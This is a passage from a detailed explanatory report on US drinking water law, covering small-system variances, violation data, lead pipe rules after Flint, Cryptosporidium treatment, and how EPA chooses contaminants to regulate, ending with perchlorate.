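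| Exemption | Systems of any size | The state | Up to three years, or nine for systems that serve up to 3,300 people and need financial help |

EPA takes the state's place where the state does not have primacy.

Exemptions can postpone compliance by up to nine years. If EPA issued a rule in 2030, the limit would normally take effect in 2033. A village that received an exemption and every possible renewal would have until 2042 to comply.

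### How EPA decides what is affordable

EPA published its affordability test in 1998. According to EPA's *Small Drinking Water System Variances*, the agency compares the total cost of supplying water that meets a new standard with 2.5% of median household income. That threshold is about $1,100 a year, which implies a median income of about $44,000.

The test covers the whole water bill, not just the cost of the new treatment. If households in a typical village already pay $500 a year for water, the $400 treatment raises the bill to $900, and EPA considers the treatment affordable. It would fail the test only if the existing bill were above $700.

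EPA applies this test to a whole class of systems with similar source water, not to each village. Once it lists an affordable technology for the class, it can't name a variance technology, and without one the states can't grant small-system variances. A village with a median income of $24,000 would then be ineligible, even if a $900 bill would take 3.75% of that income. Congress also provided a second test, in which the state applies its own criteria to the individual system, but the state can't use it to grant a variance until EPA has named a variance technology.

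By January 2021 EPA had found all its rules affordable except those on microbes, for which Congress does not allow small-system variances. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2024, five months after the PFAS rule, that these variances were still unavailable. States had therefore been unable to grant any in the 28 years since Congress created them.

In 2002, Congress ordered EPA to reconsider its policy because of the cost of treating arsenic in small communities. EPA's Science Advisory Board and the National Drinking Water Advisory Council recommended that the agency assess the cost of each new rule separately and consider lowering the threshold. The first change alone would make the test easier to pass, because EPA would compare only the extra $400 with $1,100. If EPA also lowered the threshold to, say, 0.5% of income, or $220, the treatment would fail the test. EPA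 asked for comments on several options in 2006, but Humphreys still described the 2.5% test in 2022.

The lack of variances also makes it easier for EPA to use the cost-benefit override. EPA can't loosen a limit if its benefits justify the costs to large systems and to any small systems unlikely to get a variance. When no small system can get one, EPA counts them all, and their high costs make the limit less likely to pass this test. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA set looser limits for uranium and arsenic because it expected small systems to bear most of the costs. The looser limits apply in cities too, whereas variances could have confined them to places that couldn't afford the strict ones.

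### Violations by system size

A health-based violation occurs when a system exceeds a limit or fails to treat its water as required. Other violations involve failing to test the water, report results or notify customers.

In *National trends in drinking water quality violations* (2018), Allaire, Wu and Lall followed 17,900 community water systems from 1982 to 2015. They counted a system as violating in any year when it had at least one health-based violation. They then used a regression to relate violations to characteristics of the system and its county, controlling for state and year. In an average year, 8% of the systems had a violation. In 2015, 9% did, and those systems served nearly 21 million people.

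Violations were substantially more common in rural areas than in urban areas, and the gap was larger for poor rural areas than for richer ones. Much of the gap came from violations of limits on disinfection byproducts, which include chloroform, and the gap widened after new rules on these chemicals in the early 2000s. Violations also jumped after other new federal rules, and Allaire and colleagues suggest these jumps may reflect a period of learning and adjustment.

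The study is less informative about the smallest systems. Allaire and colleagues left out systems serving 500 people or fewer because such systems often report violations poorly. More than half of today's community systems are that small, and they are the most likely to struggle with the cost of treatment. The rural gap is also only indirect evidence about system size. Allaire and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rubin, covering four rules in 2011, in which similar proportions of small and large systems had health-based violations.

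EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024) compared systems by size, using data from 49,738 systems for the 2021 fiscal year. Small systems, which serve up to 10,000 people, were 1.7 times as likely as large ones to have a health-based violation. Since about 6% of all systems had one, the rate was a little over 6% for small systems and a little under 4% for large ones. Systems owned by tribes had the highest rate, at roughly 17%.

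These rates may understate the problem. Small systems were also 1.3 times as likely to have violations involving testing, reporting or public notice, and a system that doesn't test its water can't discover that it exceeds a limit. But the number of systems with health-based violations fell by about 15% between 2017 and 2021.

In fiscal year 2022, almost 3,000 community water systems had a health-based violation, and about 22 million people drank their water, according to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. That averages more than 7,000 people per system, far more than a typical small system serves, so a minority of large systems must account for most of the people affected.

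The figures for 2023 cover violations of every kind at every type of public water system. Mitchell Williams, a law firm, reports that 72% of the 148,541 active systems had no reported violation, while 40,982 had at least one. EPA and the states took formal enforcement action against 2,398 systems and informal action against 27,149. Of the systems that EPA considered a priority for enforcement, 93% served 3,300 people or fewer. Systems of that size also make up 93% of all public water systems, so they were not overrepresented among the priority cases.

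### Would variances create two tiers of safety?

Opponents of variances object that people in small communities would get less protection than people in cities. Water & Wastes Digest's *Affordability for Small Drinking Water Systems* asks how customers would react to a proposal that raised their bills substantially and still allowed three times the contamination that EPA had considered protective.

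The extra risk depends on the contaminant. For a carcinogen that causes two extra cancers per million people for each ppb, raising the level from 5 to 15 ppb adds 20 in a million to the lifetime risk. In a village of 400 people, that is 0.008 expected cancers. But if all 4.5 million people served by the smallest class of community systems drank water with 15 ppb instead of 5, there would be about 90 extra cancers over their lifetimes.

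EPA could call 15 ppb "protective" and keep the limit at 5 ppb without contradicting itself, because a feasible limit can be stricter than the level EPA considers safe. Customers of small systems might still reasonably ask why a risk too high for the city was acceptable for them.

Supporters of variances can reply that refusing them doesn't guarantee equal protection, because a village that can't afford the required treatment may violate the limit. In the example, the village might keep supplying water with 40 ppb, while a variance would require it to install the $150 filter and reach 15 ppb. This argument works only for villages that would otherwise stay in violation. If the village would eventually have found the money to reach 5 ppb, the variance would leave its water worse.

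The number of community water systems violating the arsenic limit rose from about 70 in 2005 to about 470 in 2006, when the limit of 10 ppb became binding, according to *Drivers of Spatiotemporal Variability in Drinking Water Quality in the United States* by Scanlon, Fakhreddine and colleagues. The number peaked at about 600 in 2008 and 2009, then fell to 226 by 2020. An earlier study that Scanlon and colleagues cite found that the violating systems served an average of about 1,100 people.

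Even at the peak, the violators amounted to only about a sixth of the 3,433 systems that EPA had expected to need treatment, although exemptions may have kept some other systems from being counted. The later fall in violations suggests that many small systems could comply without a variance, given time. But customers of the slowest systems drank water above the limit for years, and a variance might have given them partial treatment sooner.

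Variances would also not address many other violations. In the 2021 fiscal year, about 31% of health-based violations at systems using groundwater came under the Ground Water Rule, which protects against disease-causing microbes, and Congress does not allow small-system variances for microbes. Humphreys reports that EPA traces most violations, particularly at small systems, to ageing infrastructure, staff shortages and a shrinking customer base. A system with a variance would still need staff to run the cheaper treatment.

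Congress has also tried to make compliance more affordable. It gives states money for revolving loan funds, and they must offer at least 15% of it to systems serving 10,000 people or fewer if there are enough eligible applications. States can use part of their federal grants to forgive loans to disadvantaged communities. The 2021 infrastructure law added $11.7 billion to these loan funds for fiscal years 2022 to 2026 and provided separate money for lead pipes and emerging contaminants.

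Small systems can also merge with larger ones. If a state or EPA approves a system's plan to merge, it suspends enforcement for two years for the violations the plan covers. The number of community systems fell from about 62,000 in 1980 to fewer than 50,000 by 2022, and Humphreys suggests that some of the decline came from mergers to comply with new rules. If the village could connect to the city's supply for $30,000 a year, each household would pay $200 for the connection and about $30 for treatment, $170 less than it would pay if the village treated its own water.

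## Required treatment where a limit cannot be measured

A limit of 5 ppb for benzene is easy to enforce because a laboratory can test the water leaving a treatment plant, and the result holds for the whole town. This kind of test doesn't work for some contaminants. Most lead enters the water after the water leaves the plant, so two neighbouring houses can have very different levels. The parasite *Cryptosporidium* can make people ill at concentrations too low for a routine test to detect.

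For such cases, the U.S. Code lets EPA replace the numeric limit with a treatment technique. EPA must first find that it is "not economically or technologically feasible to ascertain the level of the contaminant". It must then identify the techniques that would prevent known or anticipated harm to health "to the extent feasible". In the preamble to its latest lead rule, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024), EPA reads this as essentially the same standard that applies to a limit. Under that reading, it must choose the most protective treatment that is technically possible and affordable for large systems.

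Under a treatment requirement, the supplier must use the method that EPA prescribes, whereas under a limit it can choose how to comply. To use a different method, the supplier needs a variance, for which it must show that its alternative works at least as well.

### How lead gets into tap water

Rivers and wells rarely contain much lead. Lead gets into drinking water as the water corrodes service lines (the pipes that connect buildings to the water main), solder, indoor pipes and taps. EPA cites a 2008 study that found that, in homes with a lead service line, the line contributed on average 50% to 75% of the lead at the tap, indoor plumbing 20% to 35%, and the tap itself 1% to 3%.

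Many of these pipes were installed because cities wanted them. Chicago required lead service lines until a federal ban in 1986, according to the *Final Brief of Respondent-Intervenors* (2026), which NRDC and two other organisations filed to defend the 2024 rule.

The level of lead in tap water depends on the house, how long the water has stood in the pipes and whether a flake of metal breaks off, so no single figure describes a town's water. The health goal is zero because EPA knows of no safe level, but there is no enforceable limit.

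NRDC challenged EPA's decision not to set a limit for lead in the D.C. Circuit in *American Water Works Association v. EPA* (1994), arguing that any competent laboratory can measure the lead in tap water. EPA replied that a limit at the tap would make suppliers responsible for their customers' plumbing and push them into corrosion treatment so aggressive that it raised the levels of other contaminants. The court sided with EPA, accepting that measurement is "feasible" only if suppliers can be held to the result in a way that serves the Act's purposes. A treatment technique can therefore replace a limit even when laboratories can detect the contaminant.

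### The 1991 rule

EPA's first treatment technique for lead, issued in June 1991, consisted of corrosion control, treatment of the source water, replacement of lead service lines, and public education. Corrosion control means adjusting the water's chemistry, for example by making it less acidic or adding phosphate, so that a mineral coating forms inside the pipes and keeps lead out of the water. Systems serving more than 50,000 people generally had to control corrosion whatever their test results. For smaller systems, this requirement depended on samples from customers' taps.

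Suppliers had to take these samples at homes likely to have high lead levels. The water had to stand in the pipes for at least six hours before the sampler collected the first litre from the tap. A system exceeded the "action level" if more than 10% of its samples contained over 15 ppb of lead.

EPA expresses this test as a 90th percentile. Suppose a small town tests ten homes and puts the results in order, in ppb:

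1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 90

The 90th percentile is the ninth result, 12 ppb, so the town is below the action level. It would still be below if the family with 90 ppb in its water had 900 ppb instead. If the ninth home had 18 ppb instead of 12, the town would exceed the action level.

A supplier that exceeded the action level had to install or improve corrosion control, educate the public, and treat the source water if that was contributing lead. If the level stayed too high after corrosion treatment, the supplier also had to start replacing lead service lines. It broke the law only if it failed to take these steps, so a town could have a 90th percentile lead level of 40 ppb for years and still comply.

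The replacement duty was weaker than it looked. A system with 1,000 lead lines had to deal with 70 (7%) each year. It could count a line as replaced without touching it if a sample from that line contained no more than 15 ppb of lead. It could also count partial replacements, in which it replaced its own part of the pipe and left the customer's part in place. In 2011 EPA's Science Advisory Board found that partial replacement does not reliably reduce lead in the long term and may raise it for a while after the work. The system could stop once its samples stayed at or below the action level for two consecutive six-month periods, so it might stop after a year with 930 or more lead lines still in use.

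The 1991 rule reduced lead considerably, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes*. Corrosion control works well when suppliers run it properly, but the worst failures came when they changed something other than the corrosion control.

### Washington and Flint

In 2000 the water supplier in Washington, D.C., changed its disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine, which produces smaller amounts of chloroform and other byproducts. The new chemistry dissolved the coating inside the city's lead pipes, and lead levels stayed high until 2004. EPA reviewed the rule in response and tightened parts of it in 2007 but kept its structure.

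Flint, Michigan, a city of about 100,000 people, stopped buying treated water from Detroit in April 2014 and began drawing its own from the Flint River to save money. Detroit had been adding phosphate to control corrosion, but Flint added nothing for that purpose. State officials thought the city could test its water for two six-month periods before deciding whether it needed corrosion treatment. EPA thought a city of that size had to keep controlling corrosion throughout, though it conceded in November 2015 that the rule allowed differing interpretations.

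The sampling should have revealed the mistake. Flint reported a 90th percentile lead level of 6 ppb for the second half of 2014 and 11 ppb for the first half of 2015. But state officials had told the city to discard two of its 71 samples for 2015, both above 15 ppb. With those two included, the city would have exceeded the action level. Flint had also told residents to run their taps before the six-hour wait and had not confirmed that the homes it tested had lead pipes. Virginia Tech researchers tested 252 homes in the summer of 2015 and found a 90th percentile of 25 ppb. The city went back to Detroit's water that October.

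The officials misapplied the rule and threw out valid evidence, but the rule was also at fault because it gave them so much discretion. It let the people who would have to pay for any remedy choose which homes to sample, write the instructions and calculate the result. In a 2016 white paper, EPA also criticised the rule for often forcing suppliers to act only after a danger to health had been found. A numeric limit would not have solved the sampling problem, because the same officials would have used the same samples to check it.

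### How to pass a lead test

Flint's methods were not unusual. An advisory council had already raised concerns with EPA about practices that suppliers used to avoid exceeding the action level. Several were possible without falsifying anything:

- asking residents to flush their pipes before the six-hour wait, which clears out water and particles that have collected lead;
- asking them to remove or clean the aerator, the small screen on the tap that traps bits of lead;
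- supplying bottles with narrow necks, so that residents run the water slowly and dislodge less lead;
- testing only the first litre, which has mostly been standing in the tap and indoor pipes, not in the service line.

The choice of homes matters at least as much. Suppose the ten results are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 18 and 90 ppb, so the 90th percentile is the ninth result, 18 ppb. If the supplier replaces the worst home with one that tests at 1 ppb, the ninth result falls to 8 ppb. The town's 90th percentile drops from above the action level to about half of it without anyone's water getting cleaner.

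A supplier has a strong reason to do this when one result decides whether it must spend millions on pipes. Suppliers face this temptation with ordinary limits too, but they have less discretion over a benzene sample taken at the plant.

A second weakness would remain even if every supplier were honest. A supplier complies by taking prescribed steps, so its compliance record shows whether it took them, not whether people drank less lead. A law that required safeguards from AI developers would have the same weakness wherever nobody could measure the remaining risk. For lead, EPA eventually required suppliers to remove the pipes regardless of sample results.

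### From triggers to removal

EPA revised the rule in January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, and again in October 2024 under President Biden. The table compares the main requirements.

| | 1991 rule | 2021 revision | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action level | 15 ppb | 15 ppb, with some duties from 10 ppb | 10 ppb |
| Sample at homes with lead lines | First litre | Fifth litre | The higher of the first and fifth litres |
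| When suppliers must replace pipes | If lead stays above the action level after corrosion treatment | If lead exceeds the action level | Always |
| Required pace | 7% a year | 3% a year for larger systems | 10% a year on average |
| Does partial replacement count? | Yes | No | No |

The 2021 revision banned sampling instructions that told residents to flush their pipes or remove aerators first, and it required wide-mouthed sample bottles. It lowered the required pace of lead pipe replacement from 7% a year to 3%, but suppliers could no longer count partial replacements or pipes that had merely passed a test. Most of the revision never applied in practice, because EPA delayed and reviewed it after the change of administration, then told suppliers to go straight from the older rule to the 2024 one.

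Under the 2024 rule, the ten-home town with a 90th percentile of 12 ppb would exceed the new action level. It would have to tell the public within 24 hours and might have to improve its corrosion control. A system that exceeds the level three times in five years must also make filters available to all its customers. But the duty to replace lead pipes no longer depends on test results, so even a town with a 90th percentile of 2 ppb must remove its lead service lines, along with certain galvanised pipes that can absorb lead and release it later.

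Suppliers must start complying on November 1, 2027, and have ten years from then to finish. A supplier can get longer if the normal pace of 10% a year would require more than 39 replacements a year for every 1,000 connections. A city with 100,000 connections, half of them lead, would have to replace 5,000 lines a year at that pace. Its threshold is 3,900, so it could take almost 13 years. If every connection were lead, the work could take nearly 26 years. The state must check that each supplier given extra time is replacing lines as fast as is feasible.

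EPA estimated the rule's annual cost at $1.47 billion to $1.95 billion and the benefits it could value in dollars at $13.49 billion to $25.14 billion. Unlike the PFAS rule, this one would pass a cost-benefit test even if the assumptions changed slightly. EPA did not subtract from the costs the $15 billion that Congress provided in 2021 for finding and replacing lead pipes.

Mandatory replacement makes tap samples less important and the supplier's records more important, because a pipe wrongly listed as copper will stay in the ground. EPA therefore requires suppliers to publish their inventories, identify every unknown pipe by the replacement deadline and check the methods they used to classify pipes as free of lead.

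Nobody knows how many lead pipes there are. The Biden administration estimated about 9 million and the Trump administration about 4 million. Much of the difference comes from changes in method, including a new assumption that communities that sent in no data have no lead pipes. The Daily Herald notes that the Trump administration's estimate corrects some odd results, such as a figure for Florida that activists thought was far too high. Still, an inventory is meant to keep people from assuming that missing data means no lead pipes.

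### The lawsuit over the 2024 rule

The American Water Works Association, which is also challenging the PFAS limits, asked the D.C. Circuit in December 2024 to strike down the rule. As NRDC points out, the association called in 2017 for the complete removal of lead service lines. It now argues that ten years is too short because workers are scarce, and that the cost could exceed $100 billion. That is far more than EPA's estimates suggest, but even $100 billion would equal less than eight years of the rule's benefits at EPA's low estimate.

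The Trump administration surprised many people by defending the rule. In a brief filed in February 2026, EPA argued that rules based on chemical treatment and monitoring had failed, so replacing the pipes was the only way to prevent harm "to the extent feasible". It had reviewed data from dozens of utilities and concluded that the vast majority could finish within ten years.

It is harder to say whether EPA can make a supplier replace a pipe it doesn't own. In many places the supplier owns the part of the service line under the street and the homeowner owns the rest. The Act covers pipes and other facilities "under control of the operator" of a water system. EPA says a supplier controls a service line if the supplier has physical and legal access to replace it, while the association says control means ownership.

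NRDC makes a strong case against the association's reading. Congress used "owned" elsewhere in the Act and could have used it here. None of the dictionary definitions the association cites equates control with ownership. Utilities have also long told customers what pipes to install, and some can shut off water to owners who refuse to cooperate with pipe replacement. When Congress set up a fund for replacing lead pipes, it let water systems apply but excluded projects that would leave a privately owned lead section in use.

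EPA's own definition is less convincing. A supplier may have legal access to a pipe only because the homeowner has agreed to let its workers in. If the homeowner refuses, the supplier must try at least four times to persuade them, and after that the pipe can stay. On this reading, whether a pipe belongs to the public water system can depend on its owner's consent, and one could just as well say that the homeowner controls the pipe because they can refuse.

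EPA has lost on this point before, though for procedural reasons. The 1991 rule presumed that suppliers controlled the whole service line, and the D.C. Circuit struck down that presumption in 1994 because EPA had not given the public a proper chance to comment. From 2000, suppliers had to replace only the part they owned and offer to replace the rest. The court will also defer to EPA less than it did in 1994, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the agency.

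The judges heard the case on September 30, 2026. Kutzing and McProud, two consultants to water utilities, report in *Challenges to the LCRI* that nearly all the questions concerned control and that neither side seemed to fully persuade the judges. They expect a ruling around the spring of 2027. The rule remains in effect in the meantime.

If the association wins only its argument about control, suppliers might have to replace only their own sections. That would bring back the partial replacements that EPA's scientific advisers warned about. The association wants the court to cancel the whole rule. NRDC argues that if the judges find an error, they should leave the rule in place while EPA corrects it.

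In August 2026, EPA published final compliance guidance on finding and replacing lead pipes. *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) reports that critics say the guidance dwells on the obstacles utilities may face and offers work-arounds that could delay replacement.

For now, suppliers must keep an inventory of their service lines, tell customers if their pipes are or may be lead, and give notice within 24 hours when they exceed the action level. Otherwise, they mostly still follow the rule EPA adopted 35 years ago, including its 15 ppb action level.

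### Cryptosporidium and powers of ten

*Cryptosporidium* causes severe diarrhoea and can kill people with weak immune systems. Its tough shell protects it from ordinary doses of chlorine. In 1993 it passed through a treatment plant in Milwaukee and made an estimated 400,000 people ill.

EPA's health goal for the parasite is zero, but the treatment technique states how much of it a supplier must remove or inactivate, in powers of ten. Engineers call each power a "log":

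| Requirement | Share removed or inactivated | Parasites left from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2-log | 99% | 10,000 |
| 3-log | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 4-log | 99.99% | 100 |
| 5-log | 99.999% | 10 |

The log reductions from successive treatments add up. A filter that achieves 3-log removal leaves one parasite in a thousand, and ultraviolet light that achieves 2-log inactivation leaves one in a hundred of those still able to infect people. Together, the two treatments achieve a 5-log reduction.

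Under a rule that EPA issued in January 2006, suppliers test their untreated water, and the results determine how much treatment they must apply. If a river contains an average of 2 parasites per litre, a supplier that filters its water must achieve 5-log treatment in total, which leaves one live parasite in every 50,000 litres. Checking this directly would require searching tens of thousands of litres for a single microscopic organism, so the supplier monitors things it can measure, such as the cloudiness of the filtered water and the dose of ultraviolet light.

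These checks are harder to manipulate than a lead sample because instruments at the plant make them continuously and no customer is involved. They still depend on the assumption that a filter or lamp removes as many parasites in daily use as it did in the trials used to rate it.

The 2006 rule also applied to cities that don't filter their water because it comes from protected land. They had to achieve at least 2-log treatment even if they found no *Cryptosporidium*, and they had to either cover their open reservoirs of treated water or treat the water leaving them. New York City and Portland, Oregon, sued. They saw little point in spending heavily to remove a parasite that posed little threat to their customers, and argued that EPA should have weighed the cost against the benefit.

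The D.C. Circuit rejected this in *City of Portland v. EPA*, holding that the Act requires EPA to choose the most stringent feasible treatment, whether or not the benefits justify the cost. The cities could not rely on the cost-benefit override either, because Congress had ruled it out for *Cryptosporidium*.

The Act allows a state to grant a variance from a treatment technique if the supplier demonstrates that the quality of its source water makes the treatment unnecessary to protect health. Portland sampled its water intensively for a year and found no *Cryptosporidium*, and Oregon granted it a variance in 2012. Early in 2017, Portland began to find the parasite in its water. Oregon withdrew the variance that year, and Portland is now building a filtration plant.

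## Choosing which contaminants to regulate

A contaminant gets a health goal and an enforceable limit only after Congress or EPA decides to regulate it. Between 1986 and 1996, Congress made most of these decisions by giving EPA a list of contaminants to regulate and a timetable. Since then it has mostly let EPA choose. The number of regulated contaminants rose from 23 in 1986 to 83 in 1996, and has reached 100 in the thirty years since.

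### The list of 83

The 1974 Act required EPA to start with interim limits and left any further contaminants to the agency's discretion. EPA issued rules for 22 contaminants in 1975 and 1976 and added total trihalomethanes in 1979, but had added nothing else by 1986.

Congress responded by ordering rules for 83 contaminants. The order, which is still in the U.S. Code, identifies them by citing two notices from 1982 and 1983 in which EPA had announced that it was considering new rules. So Congress was holding EPA to the agency's own candidates. Even so, Senator Durenberger said during the debate that setting schedules for particular contaminants was not normally a job for legislators.

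EPA could replace up to seven of the 83 contaminants with others if regulating those others was more likely to protect public health. It had to regulate each replacement by the deadline for the contaminant it replaced.

The table compares the deadlines with the dates of EPA's rules, as listed by the Congressional Research Service. The last column includes revised rules as well as new ones and may include contaminants that were not among the 83.

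| Deadline | Rules due | Contaminants covered by rules issued since the 1986 law |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 1987 | At least 9 | None (8 followed in July) |
| June 19, 1988 | At least 40 | 8 |
| June 19, 1989 | All 83 | At most 14, counting 6 from that month |

EPA had also revised its fluoride rule two months before the law passed, so it came close to meeting the first deadline. It missed the other two by a wide margin. Between January 1991 and July 1992, it issued rules for 50 new contaminants, bringing the total to 84. The total fell to 83 in 1995 after a legal challenge to the nickel rule.

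Congress had also ordered EPA to regulate at least 25 more contaminants every three years. That schedule required another 50 by June 1995, but EPA issued no rule for a new contaminant between July 1992 and August 1996, when Congress repealed the requirement. If the requirement had lasted, EPA would have had to regulate 300 more by June 2025.

Water utilities, state regulators and EPA itself complained that the schedule was a heavy burden and took no account of which contaminants were most dangerous. Officials expected the first eight rules to prevent 32 cancers a year, 29 of them through the limit on vinyl chloride, yet each rule counted equally towards the quota. The House Committee on Commerce concluded in 1996 that the schedule had raised costs, particularly for small systems, without a matching gain in health.

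The 1993 Milwaukee outbreak strengthened these complaints. EPA regulated 84 contaminants by then, but not *Cryptosporidium*, the parasite that caused the outbreak. Members of Congress asked whether the quota had distracted the agency from microbes that could cause immediate harm.

These were good arguments against adding 25 contaminants every three years regardless of risk, but they are weaker against naming contaminants at all. Despite the missed deadlines, EPA issued most of its current drinking water rules under the 1986 law, after regulating only one new contaminant in the decade before.

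### Letting EPA choose

Since 1996, EPA has had to publish a list of candidate contaminants every five years and decide whether to regulate at least five of them. To regulate one, it must find that the contaminant may harm health, that it occurs in public water systems at worrying levels, and that a rule would meaningfully reduce the risk. Congress left the third finding to the Administrator's "sole judgment".

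This is still a quota, but it counts decisions instead of rules, so a refusal to regulate counts as much as a new standard. The statute required EPA to make 30 decisions by August 2026. It had made 46, of which 39 were refusals. EPA has been late in every round. The first decisions were due in August 2001 and came in 2003, and the fifth round was due in August 2021 and came in March 2026.

Opponents can challenge a refusal to regulate in court, but not EPA's choice of which contaminants to put on the candidate list. EPA never reaches a decision on most of the contaminants on the list. For its 2009 list, it started with about 7,500 substances and cut them to 532, then to 116. It made final decisions on only four of the 116 in that round.

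Lack of data eliminates most candidates. In the latest round, described in EPA's *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026), the agency began with 81 contaminants and groups and dropped 46 because they clearly lacked enough data on health effects or on how often they occur in treated water. It looked more closely at the other 35, tested 14 of them against the legal criteria, and made decisions on nine.

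EPA judges whether a contaminant occurs at worrying levels by comparing test results with a health reference level. For a contaminant that doesn't cause cancer, it calculates this level much as it calculates a health goal. For a carcinogen, it generally uses the concentration that corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million.

EPA therefore uses a negligible-risk level to decide whether to regulate a carcinogen, although in 1985 it rejected using such levels to set the health goal. The invented chemical that causes two extra cancers per million people for each ppb would have a reference level of 0.5 ppb. If almost no water system exceeded that level, EPA could decline to regulate the chemical. If EPA did regulate it, the agency would set a goal of zero because of the no-threshold assumption.

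### Forty-six decisions and seventeen contaminants

The table shows EPA's final decisions since 1996. Most came in the regular rounds, but EPA can also decide on a contaminant at other times.

| Year of decision | Candidate list used | Refusals | Decisions to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 60 candidates (1998) | 9 | None |
| 2008 | 51 candidates (2005) | 11 | None |
| 2011 | Outside the regular rounds | None | Perchlorate |
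| 2016 | 116 candidates (2009) | 4 | None (EPA postponed a decision on strontium) |
| 2021 | 109 candidates (2016) | 6 | PFOA and PFOS |
| 2024 | Outside the regular rounds | None | Four other PFAS |
| 2026 | 81 candidates (2022) | 9 | None |

EPA proposed limits for the four other PFAS at the same time as its preliminary decision to regulate them, a shortcut whose legality is disputed.

EPA has regulated 17 new contaminants since 1996, but most of them did not come through this procedure.

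| Rule | New contaminants | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Disinfectants and their byproducts (1998) | 6 | Ordered by Congress in 1996 |
| Surface water treatment (1998) | 1 | Ordered by Congress in 1996 |
| Radioactive contaminants (2000) | 1 | Left over from the 1986 list |
| Ground water (2006) | 3 | Ordered by Congress in 1996 |
| PFAS (2024) | 6 | Chosen by EPA |

In 1996 Congress also set a deadline for a new arsenic limit, which replaced an existing one and so doesn't add to the total. The procedure Congress designed to replace the list of 83 has led to limits for six contaminants, all in one rule issued 28 years later.

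In its *Report on the Chemical Regulation Process Under the Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) counts 209 chemicals and chemical groups that have appeared on at least one candidate list, including the latest draft. Only PFOA and PFOS later received enforceable limits. The other four PFAS aren't counted because EPA never listed them individually. Of the 209 entries, 159 have appeared on more than one list and three on all six.

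A decision not to regulate isn't always final either. EPA decided in 2008 not to regulate the chemical 2,6-dinitrotoluene, then put it back on the draft list in 2026.

### Perchlorate

Perchlorate occurs naturally and is used in rocket fuel, fireworks and airbag initiators. It blocks the thyroid gland from absorbing iodide, which the gland needs to make hormones. If a pregnant woman makes too little thyroid hormone, her child's brain may develop less well. EPA considers low enough doses safe, so the health goal for perchlorate would be above zero.

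The events behind the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Regan* (2023) began in 1998, when EPA put perchlorate on its first candidate list. Water systems tested for perchlorate between 2001 and 2005. In October 2008 EPA announced a preliminary decision not to regulate it, based on a reference level of 15 ppb.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, later investigated that decision. Its 2011 report found that EPA's assistant administrator for water had told staff to prepare a refusal to regulate and to support a specified exposure level as safe for everyone. Senior officials at EPA and other federal agencies had agreed on these instructions in a document that EPA left out of the public record. The EPA scientists who led the analysis of different age groups did not think it supported the chosen level.

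EPA asked for more comments on perchlorate in 2009, under a new administration, and considered how much water infants and children drink relative to their body weight. This produced reference levels from 1 to 47 ppb. In February 2011 EPA reversed its position and decided to regulate perchlorate, the first contaminant it had chosen to regulate under the 1996 procedure. It then had until February 2013 to propose a rule and, without an extension, another 18 months to finish it.

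#### From decision to withdrawal

EPA missed both deadlines. In 2012 it had consulted its Science Advisory Board, as the Act requires. EPA's existing method estimated how much perchlorate would reduce iodide uptake, and the board urged the agency to build a model that would estimate how that reduction would affect children. EPA developed a model linking perchlorate to hormone levels, put it through two peer reviews, and connected the hormone changes to IQ.

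In 2016 NRDC sued over the delay and obtained a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement with new deadlines. In June 2019 EPA proposed a goal and a limit, both set at 56 ppb, a level it associated with a loss of two IQ points in the most sensitive group. It also asked for comment on 18 ppb (one point), 90 ppb (three points), and having no rule.

In July 2020 EPA withdrew its 2011 decision to regulate perchlorate. It explained that its new model put the levels of concern between 18 and 90 ppb and that few water systems had that much perchlorate. NRDC sued again.

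#### Can EPA change its mind?

The D.C. Circuit ruled on May 9, 2023 that EPA had no power to withdraw the decision. Judge Sentelle's majority opinion relied on the word "shall". The Act says four times that EPA "shall" propose or issue a goal and a rule once it decides to regulate a contaminant. Congress gave EPA wide discretion over which contaminants to list, consider and select, but very little after that.

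EPA argued that the duty to use the best available science required it to reconsider. The majority answered that new science should affect the content of the rule, including how strict it is, but not whether there is one. EPA also pointed out that the anti-backsliding clause protects only rules already in force, so Congress must have left the agency free to change course before a rule takes effect. The majority rejected this because it would let EPA avoid both outcomes Congress had provided for: a refusal that opponents can challenge and a rule that EPA cannot later weaken.

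Judge Pan agreed with the result but not the reasoning. In Pan's view, nothing in the Act forbids a withdrawal, and the majority's reading could force EPA to impose testing costs on water systems for a chemical it no longer considers worth regulating. Pan would have struck down the withdrawal because EPA had relied on a level associated with a loss of one IQ point rather than a level with no known or anticipated harm.

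Pan also objected that EPA had updated its data selectively. California and Massachusetts had set their own perchlorate limits after the national testing, and EPA replaced some of the old results with newer ones from those two states. California had supplied 320 of the 540 samples in which the original testing found perchlorate, so the update could change the national results considerably. The update also meant that the success of state limits counted as evidence against a national limit.

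The majority's reading fits the text better, since the Act provides no procedure for withdrawal. But Pan was right about what could happen next.

#### A rule that EPA doesn't want

In January 2026, EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026) proposed a goal of 20 ppb and asked for comments on limits of 20, 40 and 80 ppb. The agency wrote that perchlorate failed the criteria for regulation and that it was proposing a rule only because the court required one. It estimated these yearly costs and benefits, in 2023 dollars and at a 3% discount rate:

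| Limit | Cost | Benefits valued in dollars | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ppb | $16.1 million | $8.3 million | −$7.8 million |
| 40 ppb | $11.2 million | $6.8 million | −$4.4 million |
| 80 ppb | $8.6 million | $5.3 million | −$3.3 million |

At a 7% rate, the benefits at 20 ppb fall to $1.6 million, presumably because a child's higher IQ pays off only years later.

EPA concluded that the benefits, including those it could not value in dollars, would not justify the costs at any of the three limits. About 66,000 water systems would have to test for perchlorate under any limit, though few would need to treat their water. At 20 ppb, the average cost per system, counting all 66,000, would be only about $240 a year.

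The cost-benefit override doesn't clearly solve the problem, because EPA has found no looser limit whose benefits justify its cost. *NRDC v. Regan* prevents EPA from choosing no limit. Congress apparently didn't plan for a contaminant that EPA must regulate even though no limit under consideration passes the cost-benefit test.

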